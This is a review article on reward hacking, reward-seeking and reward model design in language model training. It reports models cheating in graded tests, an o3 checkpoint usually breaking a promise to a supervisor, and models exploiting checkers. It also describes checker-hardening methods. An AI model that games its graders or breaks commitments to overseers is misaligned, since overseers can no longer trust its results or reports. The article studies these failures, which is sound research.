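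Results also depend on the tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated without being prompted to, and that when the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its estimates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

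### Training and the grader

Thaman's benchmark includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. This is strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and cheating, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because the models differ in all their later training. The Claude models that cheated in 0% of cases had also been through reinforcement learning, as part of broader training for safety and helpfulness.

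In a more controlled experiment, Çağatan and Zhao (2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*) trained small open models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) in simple grid worlds that have both a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Neither larger models nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved this. The prompts didn't state the designer's goal, though, so part of the gap may have arisen because the models didn't know it. In a test without any training, one larger model's hidden score in a racing task rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps, and another model reached 48 without being told.

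Beyond specific exploits, a model might also learn the general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of narrow habit without representing a grader at all. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker acts like a model that follows the developer's intentions, so reward-seeking is hard to observe.

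Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward some feature f, such as one of two equivalent ways to write a loop, while the developer prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

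grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

If the copies use f in 70% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap. Comparing the copies is necessary because a single set of documents about the grader could change behaviour in other ways, such as by reminding the model of the feature or leading it to infer that users like it too.

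They applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed fairly flat. A test of honesty gave a more striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

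| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Even without any invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. So the documents about honest graders made it break its promise much less often, while those about graders who want results barely changed the rate.

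Two results give the measure some support. The researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the company's leadership, and the measure identified the right authority each time on a set of short programming tasks. Another model, which Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, against 33 for the unmodified version. But the trend over training comes from a single run of an earlier-generation model, and was stronger on some tasks than others.

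Training would favour reward-seeking because attention to the grader earns reward in nearly all environments, while a trick that suits one environment earns reward only there. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The variety required follows roughly a power law in the initial rarity. The o3 results are consistent with this model but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the diversity of the training.

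Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model went on to cheat in other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, much as the ordinary version did, until the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. Its bad behaviour had spread only to tasks that looked graded.

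A stricter test can remove the incentive to cheat on a task and still leave a model that would cheat under a weaker grader. If only real solutions pass, a model that seeks reward earns the same reward as one that pursues the task for its own sake, so training does not favor the second.

### What hardening costs

Hardening a checker means repairing it so that known exploits no longer pass. On Thaman's benchmark, simple measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. They included protecting the scoring files, restricting what the agent could read, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Because the grader measured success from outside the agents' workspace, this is good evidence that the measures didn't hinder honest work.

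Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found exploitable checkers in 22% of them. Repairing checkers by hand for thousands of tasks would be slow, so they automated the repairs in a study from October 2026. Their system first moves the checker to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. One model then reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task, and a second model repairs any weakness the first one finds. This repeats for up to 15 rounds. Both models were weaker than the ones that later tested the repaired checkers, to imitate a future in which today's models prepare checkers for better ones.

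A repair can easily make a checker reject correct work, so each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed what the task requires, the known correct solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must still be able to solve the task honestly. In one case, a repaired checker accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new, legitimate one because the checker no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The system rejected the repair, and the next version included the file.

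The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of the three stronger models in the evaluation. For the two middle columns, the researchers told the model to cheat, so those rates measure how easy cheating is, not how often it happens in normal use.

| Tasks | Successful cheating | Successful cheating with the checker's code | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
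| KernelBench (53) | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA (155) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

Hardening the checkers made cheating much harder and cost about $1.50 to $4.40 per task in model fees. It didn't make them unhackable in the strict sense defined by Skalse and colleagues, and an agent that can read a checker's code still usually finds a way to exploit it.

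With the stricter checkers, honest attempts passed slightly less often on Terminal Bench and KernelBench. The drop was larger on SETA, where the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost passes may have been poor work that the new checkers correctly rejected, because Zeng and colleagues counted an honest attempt as successful if the checker passed it. But they evaluated only tasks that the weaker model could already solve. False rejections might be more common on harder tasks, where nobody has a set of correct solutions to test the repaired checkers on.

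Hardening a checker without the three tests can make it reject a lot of correct work while making it only slightly harder to cheat. When Zeng and colleagues removed the tests, the pass rate for honest attempts on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%, mostly in the first two rounds. Success rates for cheating were about five points lower than in the full system.

Neither study trained an agent against the hardened checkers, so the checkers' effect on learning is unmeasured. Hardening would reduce rewarded attempts on difficult tasks. In the invented example above, it would cut them from 4 in 100 to 2, but the lost rewards would all have been for cheating. False rejections are more worrying, and their effect depends on which solutions are rejected. If a checker rejects one correct solution in ten at random, the agent should still learn the task, probably a bit more slowly. If the rejected solutions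 all use one valid method, training will teach the agent to avoid that method, even where it is the best one.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Closing loopholes in a checker doesn't help if the checker rewards the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

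The model learned to produce what the reward counted. On 320 test questions, the average response grew from 107 words to 193, with about ten times as many citations and jargon terms. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Of the properly formatted answers, 65.7% were correct, up from 55.6% before training. But there were only about 35 such answers, and on a smaller test set the same figure fell to one in five, so this is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

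Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but many answers may simply have been cut off. The model was instructed to put its answer at the end of the response, which could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, and by the second half of training the average response had reached 250 tokens. A test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave it to future work.

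They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under a reward of this kind. Its main assumption is that an answer line doesn't affect the three features. Under that assumption, a long response scores the same with or without an answer, so the proof mostly shows that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward. The token limit makes leaving it out better, because an answer takes up space that could have been used to earn more reward.

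One remedy Sahoo and Shenk propose is to reward correctness as well, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If a response has room for an answer at the end, this favours answering whenever the model does better than chance. Short answers are harder to encourage because a bare "yes" scores about 2 points less on the surface features than a typical late response. They calculate that correctness needs a weight of more than 2 for a short correct answer to compete.

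But the model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. At its original accuracy of 55.6%, an answer scores only 0.556 − 0.444, or about 0.11, on average, so the weight would have to be about 19. At 50% accuracy, no weight would be enough, because answering would score the same on average as abstaining. Below 50%, the penalty for wrong answers would teach the model to abstain.

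## Reward models that rank answers correctly and still train slowly

The legal model went wrong because its reward ignored correctness. But a reward model can also put every answer in the right order and still be slow to train on. The form of validity at issue here is accuracy, which for reward models usually means ranking accuracy: the share of pairs of answers that the model orders correctly. If r is the model's score and r* is the true reward, a pair of answers y and y′ counts as correct when

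sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r*(y) − r*(y′))

A tie between two answers of unequal quality therefore counts as a mistake. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 5, because only the order matters. Training also depends on the size of the lead.

### The same ranking with a hundredth of the signal

Developers mostly train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods. These make an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and training pushes that number by

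π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r̄ is the average score. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and two reward models both rank them correctly:

| Answer | Probability | Score from wide model | Push | Score from narrow model | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 1 | +0.22 | 0.01 | +0.0022 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.0005 |
| Worst | 0.3 | −1 | −0.27 | −0.01 | −0.0027 |

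One training step of size 1 raises the probability of the best answer from 20% to 24.8% with the wide model, but only to 20.05% with the narrow model.

Reward variance measures this difference in spread. For a given prompt, it is

average of (r(y) − r̄)² = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

where y and y′ are answers drawn at random from the policy. The wide model's variance is 0.49 and the narrow model's is 0.000049. Because the average covers only answers that the policy tends to write, a reward model can separate brilliant answers from terrible ones and still have a low variance for a policy that writes neither.

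Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 100 would turn it into the wide model. This works for a single question, but a reward model might separate answers well on some questions and hardly at all on others, and no single multiplier can fix that.

### A lower bound on training time

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance makes training slow. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time it takes to raise the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

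C · V^(−1/3)

This holds whether one measures progress by the reward model's own score or by the true reward, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and also limits how quickly it changes. The second part is needed because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly during training.

If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. In the simple case with one number per answer, the minimum grows faster as V shrinks, in proportion to V^(−1/2). But the bound can't be used to predict training time. C includes a factor of 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, so a limit of 512 tokens divides the bound by about 2 million. The bound is also only a minimum, so training can be slow even when the variance is high.

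For the simple case, Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that orders almost every pair of answers incorrectly. The accurate model in the proof ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a score of 1 and ranks the others in reverse order, with scores close to zero. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model may order as few as 0.2% of the pairs correctly, but it scores the good answer far above the rest, so the policy moves directly toward that answer.

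How long that takes depends on the starting policy, since the guaranteed time is proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is that policy's probability of producing the good answer y. Any exact 200-word text has a minuscule probability under a language model, so the guarantee is of little use for real answers unless y stands for a kind of answer rather than an exact text. The full version of the theorem shows that there is both a slow reward model and a fast one at almost any level of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accuracy slows training.

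A third theorem shows that how good a reward model is for training depends on the starting policy. Suppose there are two good answers, and each of two reward models gives a high score to a different one and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn very slowly from the second, which gives nearly all of its answers the same score, so the scores have almost no variance. The second reward model is better for a policy that often writes the second answer but almost never the first.

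### A perfectly accurate model built to have low variance

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with ranked answers, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward.

The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy had written both answers, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. The sixth multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, so the model is perfectly accurate. All six models' scores were then rescaled to have the same overall spread.

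| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, built for low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

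The training method, RLOO, drew two answers to each prompt and used the gap between their scores. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one epoch, which in this software covers half of the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940.

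These correlations cover only six reward models, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. Reruns with the smaller Pythia-1B gave much weaker results for variance alone:

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
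| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The combined measure works fairly well, except in the run where the policy was first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues attribute that exception to the very similar variances of the five trained reward models.

The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. In the main experiment, the five trained models come in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Only the artificial model breaks this pattern. Off-policy accuracy, by contrast, tended to be higher in the models with lower variance, and its correlation with the true gain was −0.507. This matters because public benchmarks normally measure accuracy on answers that other models wrote.

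### What the low-variance model can and can't show

Razin and colleagues built the perfectly accurate reward model as an illustration. It gives the full true reward on half of the prompts and almost none on the other half, so one would expect training with it to be slower. They report similar trends with other proportions and shrinking factors, but an ordinary reward model is unlikely to have errors of this form.

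The comparison with ArmoRM is more persuasive, since nobody designed ArmoRM to have low variance. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The split of variance within and between prompts helps explain why. All models were rescaled to a total variance of about 1 across answers to 500 prompts, so ArmoRM's 0.256 means that only about a quarter of its variance was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which doesn't help determine which answer to prefer. The model trained entirely on on-policy pairs had 63% of its variance within prompts.

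In one of the Pythia-1B reruns, the scores were rescaled so that every reward model had the same average variance within prompts. The overall pattern persisted, so differences in average variance can't fully explain it. How evenly the variance is spread across prompts may also matter.

The choice of training method probably matters too. GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, draws a group of answers to each prompt and computes

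(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Under GRPO, if all the scores in a group are multiplied by 0.001, the factor cancels. The artificial model should therefore train almost as well as the true reward, with any difference coming from rounding or a small constant added to the denominator. Razin and colleagues used GRPO only in a different experiment, with public reward models.

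For a learned reward model, dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because tiny gaps between its scores may be mostly error. *Smooth Operator* (2026) describes a similar problem in tasks that require precise spatial answers. Early in training, nearly all attempts are near misses with tiny rewards, and GRPO scales the small differences between those rewards up to the size of large ones, which adds noise to the updates.

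Multiplying all scores by a constant didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest that gradient estimates from a few samples are mostly noise when the variance is low, and that the multiplier amplifies the noise too. Another likely reason is that they used Adam. This optimiser adjusts for the overall size of the gradient, so a constant multiplier changes little except the relative weight of other terms in the objective.

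### Slow learning or a worse result

The perfectly accurate model was at a disadvantage when training was limited to six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. The true reward rose faster with the less accurate models but levelled off sooner, and Razin and colleagues warn that it may eventually fall, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves. Accurate models also moved the policy less from its starting point to reach a given true reward. A developer's choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long they plan to train.

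More training might not fully rescue the low-variance model, however. The objective included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a weight λ of 0.05. Under such a penalty, the best possible policy is the starting policy with the odds between any two answers multiplied by

e^(score gap / λ)

A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million, while a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by e^0.02, a change of only 2%. The best policy under the objective is therefore almost the same as the starting policy on the prompts with shrunken scores. The model could still improve on those prompts by applying what it learned from the others, but a longer run wouldn't strengthen the incentive to change its answers there.

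By contrast, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a case in which errors only slow training. In its mathematical model, a checker passes or fails each answer with some random error. J is the probability that the checker passes a correct answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. As long as J is positive, training ends in the same place as with a perfect checker but takes about 1/J times as long. A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so training takes about twice as long. This result wouldn't apply to errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

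Low variance in a reward model's scores doesn't hurt best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.001 or by 1. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the answer with the highest true reward, so it is ideal for selection even if its scores are so close together that it would be nearly useless for training.

### Choosing a reward model for a particular policy

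Razin and colleagues tested the theorem about starting policies by training six language models with each of four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward. The number in each heading is the reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
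| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model varies with the policy. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score did best, by a margin larger than the variation between runs. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score did best for four of the six policies, including all three of the larger ones, though its lead for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is too small to mean much.

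Among reward models that people use in practice, the accuracy benchmark was a better guide than reward variance. Choosing by variance would have selected RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and it came last in true reward for four policies and third for the other two.

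*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to that benchmark and found that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-n sampling. The scores were also useful for reinforcement learning, but a high-scoring reward model could give much worse results if it was based on a different family of language models from the policy. This fits the theorem, although it doesn't show that reward variance was the cause.

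The new benchmark also tests more than ranking, using 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for leaving a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would produce plenty of variance in reward, but some of that variance would train the policy towards an arbitrary choice.

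### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Other experiments have found that more accurate reward models usually do lead to better policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the improvement of a policy trained on the proxy as a share of the improvement from training on the "true" reward.

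Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.752 for best-of-n sampling and 0.640 for PPO, another policy-gradient method. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. Still, both correlations are clearly positive, unlike the −0.283 in the Pythia-2.8B experiment. The correlation is also stronger for best-of-n, as expected if selection depends only on the order of the answers.

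The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Reversing labels mainly changes accuracy, but it probably also reduces variance. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model should predict the preferred answer with only 70% confidence, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. With 5% reversed, the gap could be about 2.9. The less accurate models would then also have had the smaller gaps, so the experiment included no accurate model with tiny gaps.

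One finding from Wen and colleagues fits less well with the emphasis on on-policy accuracy. When they measured accuracy on answers written by the policy's own starting model, the rank correlation between accuracy and results rose slightly for PPO, from 0.610 to 0.648, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.753 to 0.644. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly in both cases.

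Two experiments from 2026 give more reason not to rely on accuracy alone. *R-Align* compares two reward models that generate written judgements and have similar benchmark accuracy. Researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and following instructions, while the other collapsed. The collapse was reward hacking rather than slow training, so checking reward variance wouldn't necessarily have caught it.

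In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. No version of ranking accuracy they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative. One reason is that some reward errors do more harm than others.

### Increasing the variance

If low variance is the problem, one remedy is to spread the scores out. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each group of answers. The method maximizes the variance of the scores within a fixed range, while keeping their average the same and never reversing the order of two answers. The adjusted scores take at most three different values: the top of the range, the bottom, and one in between. For example, if four equally likely answers score 0.6,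 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted scores are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

Tests of the method used Pythia and UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. For both reward models tested, policies trained on the adjusted scores had a clearly higher true reward than those trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps.

The adjustment lowers accuracy under the strict definition because it creates ties. In the example, the third and fourth answers had different scores before and now have the same score, so a reward model that ranked all six pairs correctly would now rank only five correctly. The slightly less accurate signal still trained a better policy within a fixed budget.

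But higher variance may not be the reason it worked. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which removes any overall increase in spread and leaves only a change in the relative sizes of the gaps. In the example, ordinary GRPO would use the values 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60, while the adjusted scores give 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94. The best answer gets a stronger push upwards, and the third answer now gets a push downwards. That could plausibly speed up learning, but the bound on training time doesn't explain why it would.

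Another approach is to keep the scores and choose prompts whose rewards vary more. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward variance for a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of success. It is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, and about 0.01 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses the bound from Razin and colleagues to justify generating more answers to high-variance prompts, since most prompts in this kind of training are already too easy or still too hard.

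*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends the idea to tasks without a single correct answer, where a model grades each response against a list of criteria. The method rewrites prompts to suit the current policy, so that the policy's responses keep getting different grades. A prompt that is informative now may be too easy after more training, so methods like these have to keep adjusting.

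## Credit for partly correct answers and for intermediate steps

If a policy fails every attempt at a task, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives it nothing to learn from. One remedy is partial credit. A program that passes four of its five tests is usually closer to working than one that passes none, so a reward that reflects this measures the attempt more accurately. But it doesn't always help the policy complete the task, because the policy sometimes learns to earn the partial credit and gets no further.

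### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training, whereas most tests count every departure from the true reward as a fault. They start from the policy-gradient push described in the previous section, which is an answer's probability times how far its score is above the average.

Many errors hardly matter under this formula. Training makes any answer that scores below the average less likely, so if the average is 0 and a bad answer scores −0.5 when it deserves −0.9, the policy still moves away from it. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, because the tiny probability of those answers makes the update small. Shang and colleagues call both kinds of error benign. Their theorem about rare answers covers only a limited stretch of training, and the answer's initial probability must be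 below a limit that shrinks exponentially as that stretch gets longer. An error that is benign early in training could therefore become important later.

Other errors are harmful. A reward model that gives a bad answer the highest score can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad answer a middling score, above the average but below the best answer's, can also do harm. Training doesn't favor such an answer permanently, but the policy can keep producing it for a very long time. For the same reason, scoring a mediocre answer too low can help.

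### How a mediocre answer stalls training

Shang and colleagues consider a case in which the best answer has a true score of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all other answers have −1. They compare training on these scores with training on false scores that change only the mediocre answer's score, to −1. For example, suppose the policy starts with a 1% chance of writing the best answer, a 20% chance of writing the mediocre one, and a 1% chance of writing each of 79 bad ones.

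| Answer | Starting probability | True score | Push | False score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.016 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +0.284 | −1 | −0.004 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −1 | −0.0038 | −1 | −0.0002 |

With the true scores, the mediocre answer gets a push more than 17 times as large as the best answer's, because it is 20 times as likely and only slightly worse. Since probabilities add up to 1, its growth takes probability from the best answer as well as from the bad ones. After 60 training steps of size 1, the mediocre answer has a probability of about 99%, and the best answer has fallen from 1% to less than 0.02%. The average score is then close to 0.8, and every push is close to zero.

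With the false scores, only the best answer scores above the average, so training makes only that answer more likely. Its probability reaches 90% after about 60 steps.

The false reward looks worse by the measures in the previous section. It gives the mediocre answer the same score as all the bad ones, so it orders only about half of the pairs correctly. Its variance is also lower, at 0.04 compared with 0.54 for the true reward. Higher variance brings faster progress at first. After 50 steps, the average true score is nearly 0.8 with the true reward and still below zero with the false one. So a developer who can run only 50 steps should train on the true reward, but one who can run 100 should train on the false one.

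Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay. If the best answer starts with probability π, reaching it takes time at least of order π^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most of order π^(−1) with the false one. Because these exponents are close, making the best answer a million times rarer only about triples the guaranteed minimum ratio between the two times, although the actual ratio can be much larger.

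The proof assumes that answers have nothing in common, so what the policy learns about one doesn't carry over to the others. In a real network, similar answers become more or less likely together. Shang and colleagues show that the policy doesn't necessarily get stuck if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, but may never reach the best answer if the two require opposite changes to the network. This distinction seems important for partial credit, because a program that lacks one line of the correct solution is a step toward it, whereas a program that passes four tests by a method that can't handle the fifth may not be.

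### Partial credit for two constraints

To test this on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two extra instructions at once. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that the response met. The other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

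When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

The initial gap alone doesn't determine whether partial credit works. For some pairs with a large gap, the model quickly learned both constraints from partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. This makes sense if the model can learn to meet each constraint separately, since each would then earn its own credit. Partial credit causes trouble only if learning the easy constraint makes the model less likely to meet the hard one.

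The all-or-nothing reward also works only if the system sometimes succeeds. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment on tasks where the system almost never fully succeeded at the start. Training first on partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Counting only the errors that matter

If some errors are benign, a measure of accuracy could leave them out. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which compares a preferred answer with one or more rejected ones and counts the comparison as correct if

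highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score)

For example, suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one scores 0.3, and the policy's average is 0.5. The reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but training makes both less likely, so the mistake does not count as an error in harm-aware accuracy. Because the average depends on the policy, the same reward model can have different harm-aware accuracy for different policies.

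In their experiment with 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy also gave up less of the possible gain. But its rank correlations, like those of some other measures, stayed below 0.4. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the results for any single policy are weak evidence.

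The theory also implies that errors on improbable answers matter less, but weighting comparisons by the answers' probabilities didn't consistently improve the predictions. Harm-aware accuracy also counts some serious mistakes as correct. If an excellent answer scores below average, training makes it less likely, but the comparison still counts as correct whenever the rejected answers are below average too.

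### Rewards for promising positions

Partial credit can also get into a learned reward without anyone intending it. Suppose the staff who train the parcel robot compare two short clips. The robot ends one clip at the doorway and the other in a corner. It delivers nothing in either, but people will prefer the doorway because a delivery is more likely from there. The usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip, so the fitted model gives reward for being in the doorway itself.

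Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their model, people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of its final position, which is the reward they expect to follow if all goes well from there. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single moves from the same starting position, then with unlimited data the usual method learns the value of each position plus a constant. This learned reward already predicts people's choices as well as possible, so neither more data nor higher accuracy would correct the mistake.

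The damage can be severe, as their example with three positions shows. An agent starts at A, where each attempt to leave has a small probability of success, and then arrives at B. Each step at B gives a reward of -1. From B the agent can stay or move on to C, which gives a large reward and sends it back to A. Suppose attempts to leave A succeed 1% of the time and C gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on from B to C averages about 0.97 per step.

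Now suppose the learned reward is 5 at B, because B is a promising position. An agent that stays at B gets a learned reward of 5 per step, while one that keeps moving gets only about 1. So training on the learned reward produces an agent that stays at B forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward at B above 0.99, about 1% of the reward at C, would have the same effect.

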